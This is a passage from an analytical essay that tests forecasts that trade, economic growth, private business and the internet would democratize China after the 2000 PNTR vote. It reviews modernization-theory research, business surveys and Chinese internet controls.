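In the 1990s the Harvard economist Robert Barro found support for the broader claim. Across more than 100 countries, higher incomes and more primary schooling predicted more freedom later. Political institutions took about two decades to catch up with economic and social change.

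### Rowen's calculation

Rowen derived a date from this pattern in two steps. He started from an income of $8,000 per person, above which only oil exporters were Not Free. His 2007 article, *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?*, gives this figure in 1995 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. When he repeated the comparison with 1998 figures, he found 31 countries above $7,500. Freedom House rated 28 of them Free and the other three, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore, Partly Free.

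He then projected when China would reach the line. The 2001 version started from an income of $1,750 in 1990 and assumed growth of 4.5 percent a year, a cautious rate given that China had averaged 6 percent over the previous two decades. That gave $7,500 by 2020, in 1998 dollars. His 1996 forecast had started from $1,950, which a Stanford colleague told him was too high, and he attributed the change in the forecast date from 2015 to 2020 to this error. But at 4.5 percent growth, starting with an income 10 percent lower means reaching any given income only about two and a half years later, so the correction explains about half of the change.

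Rowen conceded that no strong theory supported the link between income and freedom. He relied on the strength of the pattern.

China's economy grew faster than Rowen had assumed. In 2007 he reported that income per person had risen by 8.5 percent a year over the past decade, to about $6,000. Ten years at that rate leave a country 46 percent richer than ten years at 4.5 percent. Hot Air's *Five ways China could become a democracy* (2013), a reposted essay, put income per person at around $9,100 in early 2013. That is roughly $6,400 in 1998 dollars, compared with about $5,800 on Rowen's 2001 path. From there, China needed to grow by only a little over 2 percent a year to reach $7,500 by 2020, and it grew much faster.

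The failure of the 2015 forecast is partly excusable, because the 2013 figure was about $6,000 in 1995 dollars and China may still have been somewhat short of $8,000 two years later. This does not apply to 2020 or 2025, and it does not explain why China's freedom ratings failed to improve while its income multiplied. Rowen predicted China's growth correctly, but the political change he inferred from it did not happen.

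One flaw in the inference is that Rowen's rule described rich countries in a single year. Many of them had been democracies for decades, so they could not show what happens to a Not Free country as it gets rich. The rule also worked better in 1996 than it would have a few years earlier. In 1985 dollars, the $8,000 line is about $5,700, and in 1988 income per person was $10,433 in East Germany and $6,866 in Bulgaria, both one-party communist states. Their regimes fell soon afterwards, which removed the counterexamples from Rowen's data. Their fall could count as support for the theory, but both countries had passed the line years before, and their regimes fell when the Soviet Union stopped protecting them.

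Rowen also overlooked what Barro's two-decade delay implied for his own dates. In 2007 he cited that delay to explain why China was less free than its income would predict. If institutions take that long to catch up, a country that reaches the income threshold around 2015 should become freer in the mid-2030s.

A later test produced almost the same date. Chin (2017), in *The Longest March*, replicated Rowen's forecasting model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030 to 2035. According to Daily Times' *Is democracy in China's future*, Chin used data from 140 countries at five-year intervals from 1950 to 2015, and the model included each country's income and political history. Chin was forecasting democracy, which is a higher standard than a Partly Free rating. Still, anyone who trusted this kind of model had little reason to expect China to be a democracy by now.

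### Creating democracies and keeping them

Przeworski and Limongi's *Modernization* (1997), the most important challenge to modernization theory, appeared more than three years before the House voted on PNTR. It pointed out that rich countries could be mostly democratic for two different reasons. Wealth might turn dictatorships into democracies, or it might only keep democracies from collapsing, however they began.

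Lipset's pattern could arise solely because democracies last longer in rich countries. Suppose, for illustration, that every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year, while democracies collapse at a rate of 6 percent a year in poor countries and 0.1 percent in rich ones. In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies would settle at the transition rate divided by the sum of the transition and collapse rates. That is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 percent, among poor countries and 2 / (2 + 0.1), or 95 percent, among rich ones. Income and democracy would be closely correlated even though income had no effect on whether dictatorships became democracies.

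To see which explanation fitted, the two political scientists classified the regimes of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. Then they counted how often regimes changed at each level of income:

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy | Yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship |
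|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Above 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Wealth clearly protected democracies. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055. Dictatorships became more likely to fall as incomes rose to about $6,000, and less likely to fall as incomes rose above that level.

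Przeworski and Limongi found no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies. They thought the theory could make predictions only if dictatorships were fairly sure to fall at some income, and they could not find such an income. Only 19 dictatorships had grown over a long period and passed $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely to be a democracy as a dictatorship. South Korea and Portugal democratized within about three years of passing it. Spain took twelve years, and Singapore, which passed it in 1972, was still a dictatorship when the data ended.

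They also warned against explaining transitions after the fact. Taiwan was Rowen's main model for China because it had democratized as it grew rich. But if its dictatorship had a 2 percent chance of falling each year for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about a 50 percent chance of falling by 1995, even if Taiwan had stayed as poor as it was in 1961. They compared crediting growth for such a transition to blaming old age for the death of a woman who ran a 1 percent risk of a fatal accident every year and was killed by a falling brick at 78.

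Their table supports modernization theory more than their conclusion does. A dictatorship with an income between $5,000 and $6,000 was more than twice as likely to fall in a given year as one between $2,000 and $3,000. The lower rate above $7,000 is based on one transition in 30 country-years. But the table doesn't support the Hot Air essay's claim that few dictatorships without oil can survive above $6,000. Dictatorships that rich were more likely to survive a given year than to fall, and there had been very few of them.

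### The case for modernization theory

Boix and Stokes (2003) replied in *Endogenous Democratization* that few rich dictatorships were left to study because growth had already turned most of the others into democracies. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies. Whatever made them democratic happened before 1950, so a study starting that year could not detect it.

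When they extended the data back to 1850, they found that income had a strong effect before 1925. The yearly chance of a transition to democracy rose from less than 5 percent at an income of $1,000 to more than 20 percent at $3,500. After 1945, income raised the chance only modestly. The postwar effect was larger when they left out countries under Soviet control, where an outside power blocked democracy whatever the local income.

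This is good evidence that growth helped bring democracy to Western Europe, but it is weaker support for a forecast about China, which belongs to the later period. The Soviet exception also counts against the forecast, because it suggests that a determined enough power can cancel the effect of income, and China's ruling party had that determination itself.

*Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2006) found a mistake in a 2000 book by Przeworski, Limongi and two co-authors. To decide whether income helped end dictatorships, the book tested whether income's effect on dictatorships differed from its effect on democracies, when it should have tested whether the effect on dictatorships differed from zero. With the right test, one of the book's main models showed a clear effect of income on transitions to democracy. In another model, which included more control variables, the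 correction made the effect disappear.

Epstein and colleagues then ran their own analysis of 169 countries from 1960 to 2000, with a middle category of partial democracies for countries that had, for example, elections but weak limits on the ruler. Higher income made countries more likely to leave autocracy, though it had a much stronger effect on whether full democracies survived. They thought earlier studies had missed the effect on autocracies because those studies classified every country as either a democracy or an autocracy.

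They also found that fast growth made autocracies less likely to democratize, after accounting for income level. So the growth that was moving China towards Rowen's line was also helping the party stay in power. Przeworski and Limongi's figures fit this finding, with dictatorships becoming democracies in 1.8 percent of the years that followed growth and 2.6 percent of the years that followed a decline.

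### Comparing each country with itself

In all these studies, what looks like an effect of income might still be the effect of something that accompanies it. For example, the way a country was settled or colonized may have made it both richer and more democratic. Rich countries would then be more democratic even if income had no political effect.

*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2004) deals with this problem by using country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline to absorb everything about it that stays the same over time. The test is then whether Colombia, for example, becomes more democratic, relative to its own past and to the world trend, when it becomes richer. The fact that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia no longer counts as evidence for the theory.

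"Income and Democracy" measured democracy by Freedom House's political rights ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Without fixed effects, the income coefficient was 0.072, so a 10 percent rise in income went with a rise of about 0.007 in the score five years later. With fixed effects, the coefficient fell to 0.010. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate, was 0.035, so the true effect could easily be zero.

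Even the larger number implies a modest change. Allowing for effects that build up over time, Rowen's projected rise in China's income from $3,000 to $7,500 would eventually add about 0.22 to the score, or about one and a third points on the seven-point political rights rating. China had a 7, the worst possible rating, and the gain would not have been enough to make it Partly Free. The estimate with fixed effects gives each country its own baseline, so it would not support Rowen if he replied that China was also due to catch up with other countries at its income level.

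Two standard errors above the 0.010 estimate is 0.080, so that estimate alone does not quite rule out the original effect, although some of the other methods Acemoglu and colleagues used do. Fixed effects also cannot remove causes that change over time, and they make errors in the income figures matter more. As a check, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at changes in income that came from past savings rates or from the growth of a country's trading partners, and again found no positive effect on democracy. Income and democracy did rise together over the past 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that countries set out on different paths at turning points such as colonization, and that some of those paths led to both wealth and democracy.

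### Did joining the trade system help?

Supporters of PNTR expected WTO membership to promote reform through outside rules as well as through growth. *International Organizations and Democratization* (Cooper 2003) tested whether membership had promoted reform elsewhere, using data on membership of the WTO and its predecessor from 1948 to 1999. Cooper worked at the Stanford research center that Rowen co-directed.

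Members were democratic in 54 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 24 percent for nonmembers. But once she accounted for income, growth and past regime changes, membership had no significant effect on whether a dictatorship became a democracy. She concluded that democracies were probably more likely to join.

Cooper also looked at 97 countries ten years after they joined. By her figures, 52 had been dictatorships when they joined, and three of these (Peru, the Philippines and Zambia), or about 6 percent, had become democracies. Six other countries had gone from democracy to dictatorship.

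Cooper's test could miss slower changes, and China accepted more demanding terms than many earlier members. Mexico's politics opened up considerably in the thirteen years after it joined the GATT in 1986, though it did not yet meet her definition of a democracy. But Cooper found that non-members such as Algeria had also become more open. Similarly, Epstein and colleagues found that trade helped full democracies last but did not help autocracies become more democratic.

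### What a forecaster could have known in 2000

Boix and Stokes, Cooper, Acemoglu and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues all published after China had joined the WTO, too late to inform the vote. In 2000 a forecaster could have read Barro on one side and Przeworski and Limongi on the other. Rowen's 2001 paper cites a 1996 article by Przeworski, Limongi and two co-authors, but only for its finding that democracies become very stable once countries are rich.

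The forecaster could also have worked out a base rate. If a dictatorship has a yearly chance h of becoming a democracy, its chance of lasting one year is 1 − h, and its chance of lasting n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one transition is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Przeworski and Limongi found that, across all dictatorships, the chance of becoming a democracy was 2.06 percent a year. At that rate, a dictatorship would have a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9794²⁵) of becoming a democracy over the 25 years from 2000 to 2025.

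Epstein and colleagues' figures seem to suit Rowen's forecast better, since they count partial democracies and Partly Free is a lower bar than democracy. In an average year, 2.1 percent of autocracies became partial democracies and 0.7 percent became full ones, for a total of 2.7 percent when added before rounding. Their 2006 paper uses data only through 2000.

Under modernization theory, a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy should rise with its income. China's income of $3,000 per person in 1998 is about $2,000 in 1985 dollars. If it grows at Rowen's 4.5 percent a year and we apply the rate for each income level in Przeworski and Limongi's table, the yearly chance is below 3 percent until 2013 and then rises to between 5 and 6.5 percent.

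None of these rates distinguishes China from a military junta, though China's ruling party had won power in a revolution and controlled the army, the courts and the press. Communist parties that came to power largely through their own revolutions or wars ruled the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Albania, China, Vietnam and Cuba. By 2000 these six regimes had ruled for roughly 300 years combined, and three had fallen, a rate of about 1 percent a year. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six regimes, and the three that fell did so at almost the same time.

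| Basis for the yearly chance | Yearly chance | By 2015 | By 2020 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary communist regimes, rough count | 1% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| All dictatorships (Przeworski and Limongi) | 2.06% | 27% | 34% | 41% |
| Autocracies becoming at least partial democracies (Epstein and colleagues) | 2.7% | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| Dictatorships at China's projected income (Przeworski and Limongi) | 1.6% to 6.4% | 33% | 48% | 63% |

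No row supports Rowen's claim that Partly Free by 2015 was "a good bet". The last row would have justified a forecast of somewhat better than even odds by 2025, which is respectable support for modernization theory. But its higher rates rest on only 13 transitions, some of them in Soviet satellites whose regimes fell together in 1989. The formula also assumes that each year's chance of a transition is independent of earlier years, although a regime that survives a crisis may learn from it.

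The gap between the first and last rows comes mostly from a judgment about which countries China resembled. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China, raised this problem when Rowen renewed his forecast in the Journal of Democracy. In *How Will China Democratize?* (2007), Pei thought it might be premature to name a date and warned against underrating the party's will and skill in keeping power. He went further in his 2021 essay *China: Totalitarianism's Long Shadow*, arguing that formerly totalitarian regimes are far more able than ordinary dictatorships to neutralize the liberalizing effects of growth.

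The 1 percent in the first row is also the chance that the regime would fall, and a fallen dictatorship does not always become a democracy. The political scientist Barbara Geddes counted 85 authoritarian regimes that collapsed in the wave of transitions that began in the 1970s. Epstein and colleagues report that 30 of them became stable democracies, 34 gave way to new authoritarian regimes, and 21 remained contested and unstable. If a Chinese collapse followed the same pattern, the 22 percent chance of one by 2025 would mean only about an 8 percent chance of a stable democracy.

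## Whether private business weakened the party

Cross-country averages show how often dictatorships fell at each income level, but not why. Clinton expected the growth of private business to loosen the Communist Party's hold on daily life and create people who would demand a say. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, predicted in 2000 that China's new middle class "will eventually demand broad acceptance of democratic values" (quoted in *Trade Barrier*, a skeptical 2001 article in The New Republic).

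*Reform and Openness* (Gallagher 2002) reports that the state sector's share of industrial output fell from nearly 80 percent when economic reform began in the late 1970s to 28 percent in 1998. Firms belonging to towns and villages produced part of the rest, so private owners had not taken over everything the state gave up. Still, anyone voting in 2000 could see that the party had given up much of its direct control over industry without loosening its hold on politics.

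### Taiwan and South Korea as models

Supporters of the argument had recent examples near China in Taiwan and South Korea. Both had grown rich under authoritarian governments that promoted private business, and they became democracies around the end of the 1980s.

In South Korea, the government steered credit to the chaebol, a few huge conglomerates. By 1984 the ten largest accounted for 67 percent of manufacturing sales. When the economy opened in the early 1980s, they could also borrow abroad and needed the government less. In Taiwan, most of the growth came from small and medium-sized firms whose owners were ethnic Taiwanese, while people from mainland China dominated the ruling party. Many members of the Taiwanese opposition were professionals with social ties to these firms.

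Business did not lead the campaign for democracy in either place. In Gallagher's account, it mattered because it had become independent enough to break its alliance with the government, which gave opposition movements more room. The two cases support the claim that owners who can do without the government weaken it, which is narrower than DeLay's expectation that owners would want democracy.

The New Republic pointed out that both places had also been de facto protectorates of the United States. It contrasted them with Germany and Japan a century earlier, where a business class too weak to govern alone had sided with an authoritarian state that was making it rich. A forecaster in 2000 therefore had to ask which kind of business class China was producing.

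### Why foreign investment came first

Gallagher, a political scientist, argued that China's leaders had kept control largely because they let in foreign companies before they sold state firms or allowed a large private sector to develop. A 1979 law permitted joint ventures with foreigners, and in 1980 the government set up four special economic zones in the southeast. By 1994 it had extended the zones' favorable terms to every province. The party did not approve the sale of small and medium-sized state firms until 1997, and private business gained stronger constitutional protection only in 1999.

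The foreign firms served as a testing ground for capitalist employment. They hired mostly young people, many of them women from poor rural areas, on short contracts with few benefits. State firms gave their urban workers the "iron rice bowl", meaning a job for life, housing and medical care. The new recruits had never had these benefits, so the foreign firms could introduce the new terms without taking the benefits away from anyone.

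Competition then spread the new practices. Local governments outbid one another for investors, and state firms lost customers and skilled staff to foreign ones. State managers complained that the competition was unfair and demanded the same freedom to hire and fire. The government had written flexible labor rules for foreign companies, and in 1995 a national labor law based largely on those rules took effect for all firms. By then, urban workers had little common interest to defend. Skilled employees could earn more by leaving, older ones stood to lose their security, and migrants were competing for the jobs.

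Foreign competition also gave the party a way to justify privatization. When a communist party sells state firms, people may ask why it should still rule. China's leaders could answer that the sales would save Chinese industry from foreign competitors. Clinton had expected this competition to weaken the party, but in Gallagher's account it helped the party abandon its promises to urban workers and stay in power.

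She compared China with four other countries:

| Country | How it opened its economy | Political effect, according to Gallagher |
|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign investment first, then sales of state firms and support for private ones | Divided workers, and fewer demands for political change |
| Soviet Union | Reform of state firms, with little growth outside them | Reform threatened managers and workers directly, failed, and discredited the system |
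| Hungary | Legal private business from 1980 | Owners and their partners inside the state became a rival elite |
| South Korea | Large domestic firms, little foreign investment | Big business outgrew its dependence on the government |
| Taiwan | Many small domestic firms, little foreign investment | Business outside the ruling group gained strength |

From 1993 to 1997, foreign investment made up 14.6 percent of fixed investment in China, against 1.1 percent in South Korea and 2.8 percent in Taiwan. But a comparison of five countries cannot settle the matter, because they differ in many other ways. By Gallagher's figures, foreigners invested $306 billion in China from 1979 to 1999, about $290 billion of it after 1989. Foreign investment therefore explains little about why the party survived 1989, when it used the army. It better explains why the sale of state firms in the late 1990s did not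 lead to a revolt.

Force also played a part. In *Openness Isn't Enough* (2003), a shorter version of her argument, Gallagher adds that the authorities often charged worker organizers with subversion and tried them in secret. In *Disincentives for Democratic Change in China* (2006), Wright doubts that workers accepted the party's nationalist case at all. Labor disputes were very common, and she thinks state workers still wanted the old socialist guarantees, which only the party showed any interest in providing. If she is right, their silence about democracy did not mean they approved of the party's policies.

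Gallagher thought that foreign investment had delayed political change but had not stopped it, and that courts, contracts and a growing middle class might still create the conditions for democracy. She gave no date, so we cannot tell from the years since whether she was right.

### What business owners and managers wanted

In *China's New Business Elite*, published three years before the vote on PNTR, Pearson (1997) looked for the people Clinton described. She interviewed Chinese managers of foreign companies in 1991 and 1995, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. She chose them because they were freer from the state than almost any other group, and reasoned that if they did not press for political change, others were unlikely to.

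She gives evidence that the party lost control over managers in foreign companies. The party had long kept a file on every employee that recorded political behavior and could affect promotion and housing for life. These managers could leave their files at a "talent exchange center" for as little as 25 yuan (about five dollars) a month. "They don't care what you do," one manager said of the center. Another had changed jobs five times in less than three years. Many of the managers disliked the regime, but they wanted to escape politics rather than take part in it. They formed few ties with one another and used personal connections with officials to get what they needed.

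So the party lost some control over these managers, as Clinton expected, but they did not respond by demanding rights. Pearson's reasoning about everyone else is less certain, because people who can easily leave a bad employer have less reason to protest than people who cannot, and the labor disputes came from workers with fewer choices.

Bruce Dickson, a political scientist at George Washington University, surveyed owners of larger private firms in 1997 and 1999. *Red Capitalists in China* (2003), the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his talk on the results, reports that the surveys covered about 600 entrepreneurs and 200 local officials in eight counties, half relatively developed and half relatively poor. Forty percent of the owners belonged to the party, compared with about 5 percent of the population, and another quarter wanted to join.

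Dickson found that the opinions of business owners and officials were closer together in richer counties than in poorer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if business grew apart from the state as the economy developed. In the richer counties, more than 70 percent of owners thought that their business associations represented the government's views, compared with 40 percent in the poorer ones. However, more than two-thirds of owners believed that they could affect policy, while three-quarters of officials believed that owners could not.

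*Capitalist Development, Entrepreneurial Class, and Democratization in China* (An Chen, 2002) explains why business owners might fear democracy. Chen interviewed more than 130 people between 1998 and 2000, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai and the coastal provinces. About one in six was a wealthy business owner and about half were middle class. More than three-quarters of the entrepreneurs distrusted free elections, which they associated with street protests and a government desperate to please the poor majority. Television coverage of Russia's troubles in the 1990s had strengthened this fear. Owners also relied on officials for loans, licenses and protection, and local governments usually sided with them against their workers.

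Many of the middle-class people he spoke to wanted political reform, but by that they meant less corruption and limits on officials' power over the market. They did not want peasants and laid-off workers to choose the government. Rising inequality helps explain why. China's Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it, rose from 28.8 in 1981 to 40.3 in 1998. Wright argues that capitalism elsewhere often replaced a very unequal agrarian order, so the new classes had less to fear from equal votes, whereas in China it replaced a fairly equal planned economy.

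An Chen thought the middle classes in South Korea and Taiwan had turned towards democracy once they made up more than half the population. He estimated that China's middle class was at most 4 percent of its population. By this account, a forecaster in 2000 should have expected little pressure from the middle class for a long time.

Later and larger studies support the general picture. In *Capitalism without Democracy*, Tsai (2007) drew on hundreds of interviews and a national survey of private entrepreneurs, and found that most felt the system generally worked for them. For *Allies of the State*, Jie Chen and Dickson (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 owners in five coastal provinces in 2006 and 2007. They found that most favored elections with several candidates under one-party rule, but not competition between parties or a right to demonstrate.

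People in a dictatorship may hide their opinions from interviewers. An Chen had to abandon a planned questionnaire because entrepreneurs were too cautious to answer one that had not come through official channels. Wright looks at behavior instead, and finds that only three of the 151 most prominent members of the China Democracy Party, an opposition group formed in 1998, were private entrepreneurs. Private entrepreneurs were also rare in the whole population, which weakens this evidence that they avoided opposition. Dickson's rough estimate was 2.5 million nationwide, or about 0.2 percent of the population, so their 2 percent share of the opposition's leaders was about ten times as large.

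### How the party absorbed business

In 1989 some business owners acted as the theory predicted. Private entrepreneurs in Beijing gave the student protesters money and transport. The most prominent of them, Wan Runnan, had founded what was then China's largest private company. That summer the party banned recruiting private business owners as members.

Local officials often ignored the ban, because their careers depended on economic growth, which the owners were providing. In 2001 Jiang Zemin, the party leader, proposed admitting entrepreneurs openly, and the party formally ended the ban in late 2002. Wright reports that Jiang wanted to keep entrepreneurs from joining forces with democracy activists. China's leaders evidently saw the danger that American supporters of trade were counting on, and acted to prevent it.

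It is less clear that party membership made owners loyal. Two-thirds of the party members in Dickson's survey had joined before they went into business, so the party had recruited only a minority of them as owners. *Allies of the State* (2009), an article based on the survey in the five coastal provinces, concludes that owners' support for the regime depended far more on their values than on party membership or ties to the state. The party may have had less need to win owners over than its leaders feared.

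Control of credit strengthened the party. According to Gallagher, state firms accounted for about 30 percent of industrial growth but received more than 70 percent of loans. Commenting on Dickson's talk, Minxin Pei argued that control over finance let the party buy off opponents and reward allies. He warned that business might turn against the party if the rewards ran out.

In Dickson's survey, fewer than one firm in five had a party organization. Under Xi Jinping, the party has pushed private companies to set up party branches, and in September 2020 its leadership instructed officials to strengthen their work among private business people. Two months later, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma also founded, 18.2 billion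 yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

Governments elsewhere also fine technology companies for similar conduct, and Ant's lending did carry financial risks. But Ma was one of the richest people in China and a party member, and neither let him resist. The chaebol had gained independence by borrowing abroad, whereas Ant was about to raise money by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, and regulators could stop the sale.

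### Growth without the freedom to organize

The party gave up control of many firms, jobs and homes and still kept power. *Development and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2005) offers a general explanation. To win power, opponents of a government have to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a plan. Economic growth makes this easier by bringing people into cities, improving communications and expanding education. Rulers can respond by restricting the things that matter most to opponents and least to the economy.

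Bueno de Mesquita and Downs call these things "coordination goods". They list a free press, access to higher education, political rights such as free speech and peaceful protest, and broader human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest. Rulers can safely provide primary schools, public transport and health care, which help the economy and please the public.

A study of about 150 countries from 1970 to 1999 found that allowing a free press and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent, while other public goods either made no difference or helped it survive. For example, a government with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years. If a free press and civil liberties lowered its yearly chance to about 74 percent, its chance of lasting five years would fall to 22 percent.

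The real effect may be smaller, because a free press can be a result of a government's weakness as well as a cause. A government that is already losing control may be unable to silence newspapers. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs also found that growth combined with restrictions on coordination goods made democratization less likely for at least five to ten years, which agrees with Epstein and colleagues' finding that fast growth helped autocracies last.

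China fits most of the theory well. It banned independent unions, controlled the press and allowed business associations that officials usually led. Higher education is the exception, since the party has stayed in power despite the enormous rise in the number of graduates. The party seems to have needed fewer restrictions than Bueno de Mesquita and Downs listed, mainly those on the freedom to organize and to publish. They also found that governments could sustain growth under such restrictions "except at the highest levels of per capita income". China may still have to choose between growth and control as it becomes richer, although they named no income at which this would happen.

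### Where the prediction partly held

Clinton was right that the party would control less of daily life. According to a review of Dickson's book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, Chinese people can own homes, travel and work outside the state sector without the party controlling these choices. The reviewer concludes that the party lost some of its power over ordinary lives but kept most of its political power.

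Business owners also changed some of the rules, though they seldom demanded changes. Some registered their firms as collective enterprises, known as wearing a "red cap", because private firms had less protection. Tsai argues that such quiet arrangements between owners and local officials led to major reforms in the formal rules and made private business more secure. She thinks they may have achieved more than voting, lobbying or protest would have. These gains were economic liberalization and, in a limited sense, influence over government, but other citizens did not gain the right to organize or publish.

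## Whether the internet escaped state control

In 2000 many Americans expected the internet to let Chinese citizens publish and organize regardless of the law. Clinton's remark that controlling it was like trying to nail Jell-O to a wall is probably the best-known line of the PNTR debate. His prediction is also the closest precedent for forecasts about AI, because it concerned the political effects of a new information technology.

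### Why control looked impossible

The belief that information technology would undermine authoritarian governments is older than the web. In June 1989 Ronald Reagan predicted that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism, and within months the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), Kalathil and Boas trace later optimism about the internet partly to that coincidence and partly to the libertarian views of its early users.

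Forecasters expected millions of people to go online as equipment and connections became cheaper. Because all of them could write as well as read, censors who had once supervised a few hundred editors would face millions of authors, and no police force could read everything they wrote. The government could still cut the connection, but they argued that a country without it would stay poor because a modern economy needed it. Christopher Kedzie, a researcher at RAND, called this the "dictator's dilemma". A ruler who wanted growth would have to accept a free flow of information, and citizens who saw how other people lived would demand the same freedoms.

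Most supporters gave no date. The journalist Robert Wright came close when he wrote that resistance to the internet's political logic would "plainly be futile within a decade or two". Kalathil and Boas quote him in their 2003 book, so even the two-decade limit has passed.

The evidence for the theory was thin. Kedzie compared 144 countries and found that those with more network connections had more political freedom, but he acknowledged that this could not settle which caused which. His latest data came from 1993, when poor countries had hardly any internet. The political scientist Pippa Norris used newer figures and concluded that political change spread the internet, not the other way around. Studies of income and democracy had also struggled to tell cause from effect.

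### What skeptics found within months of the vote

On 23 October 2000, thirteen days after Clinton signed the PNTR law, Drake, Kalathil and Boas (2000) quoted the Jell-O line in *Dictatorships in the Digital Age* and questioned its basis. They called the forecast a "black box" explanation, one that doesn't describe how the cause produces the result. They wanted to know who would use the internet, for what, and how governments would respond, though they did not rule out that it might help democracy.

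In China they found that the government was both promoting and restricting the internet. It had arrested Huang Qi for running a human rights website, and Lin Hai for giving a pro-democracy magazine a list of e-mail addresses. It had shut down Falun Gong websites inside the country and blocked those abroad. Chinese web companies hired censors, known as "Big Mamas", to police their own bulletin boards. Foreign investors also kept quiet about politics, because they needed official approval to do business. Some users were strongly nationalist, and after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 they filled government-backed chat rooms with anti-Western messages.

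The next summer, two of the three researchers extended the argument in *The Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2001), which compared China with Cuba. China encouraged people to go online, and by its own count 22.5 million had done so by the end of 2000. Cuba kept nearly everyone off. Only 60,000 of its 11 million people had e-mail accounts, and at most half of those accounts could send messages abroad. Both governments stayed in control, partly through blocking and arrests and partly by using the internet for their own purposes, such as propaganda and, in China, closer supervision of local officials. RFE/RL (2001) reported the findings the same week, so anyone following the subject could have known of them before China joined the WTO.

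Their 2003 book added Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Saudi Arabia had delayed public access for several years until its filters were ready. Singapore had connected nearly everyone and relied mostly on regulation and self-censorship. The internet did not seriously threaten the regime in any of the eight countries, and Kalathil and Boas concluded that it was not inherently a threat to authoritarian rule.

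All eight regimes were still standing when the study was written, so it cannot show how often the internet helps to topple a government. The study left out Indonesia, where students used e-mail to coordinate the protests that helped bring down President Suharto in 1998, because Kalathil and Boas distrusted anecdotes and the internet had barely reached Indonesia at the time. Egypt, the only one of the eight countries that placed no real restrictions on the internet, had a revolution in 2011, and its organizers used Facebook to call people into the streets. The army took power two years later. Kalathil and Boas had allowed that the internet could help unrest escalate in a crisis, and they claimed only that state control would last for the short to medium term.

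### How China made companies do the policing

China gave companies most of the work of policing online messages. People who argued that there were too many messages to police had assumed that the police would have to read them. The *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000), a decree of China's cabinet, the State Council, required every commercial website to hold a license and every other website to register. It banned nine kinds of content, including anything that harmed "national honour and interests", spread rumors or endangered social stability. A company that found such material on its site had to remove it at once, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

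The decree also required news sites and bulletin boards to record what appeared and when, and internet providers to record each user's account, time online and telephone number. Both had to keep the records for 60 days and hand them over to investigators on request. In serious cases, the authorities could suspend a company that broke the record-keeping rules, and could cancel the license or close the website of one that failed to remove and report banned material. Companies also needed a ministry's approval before selling shares or forming a joint venture with foreigners.

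China's State Council adopted the decree on 20 September 2000, the day after the U.S. Senate passed the PNTR bill. The Chinese government was writing rules to control the internet while the bill's supporters were still arguing that trade would make it uncontrollable.

From 1996, all traffic between China and the rest of the world passed through a small number of state-controlled networks, so the government could filter it at a few points. This became the basis of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. By the mid-2010s it blocked 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites. Chinese companies offered substitutes for blocked services, such as Sina Weibo for Twitter and RenRen for Facebook. China could therefore have a large internet economy without giving its citizens access to most of the foreign internet.

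The government deliberately left some of the holes in the firewall open. A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts traffic, which hides its destination from the filters. Many businesses in China depend on VPNs. The authorities seldom shut them all down, but they interrupt cheaper ones at sensitive times, such as the yearly meeting of the National People's Congress. This gave China a way out of the dictator's dilemma, because companies that needed foreign websites could reach them, while the expense and trouble meant that few ordinary users tried. About 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for tools to get around the firewall.

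Surveillance and identity rules made users more careful. In 2001 the police inspected more than 60,000 internet cafés in three months, and many cafés installed software that let the police monitor customers' browsing remotely. A 2012 national decision required companies to collect the real names of people signing up for internet access or for services that let them post, and the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in 2017 extended the requirement to instant messaging. Users can still use nicknames, but the police can learn their real names from the company. A few publicized arrests can then make many users careful. A schoolteacher, Jiang Shihua, received a two-year sentence for posting a call to overthrow the Communist Party on a city website.

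### What the censors delete

The best evidence about Chinese censorship comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They collected more than 3.6 million posts on 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei.

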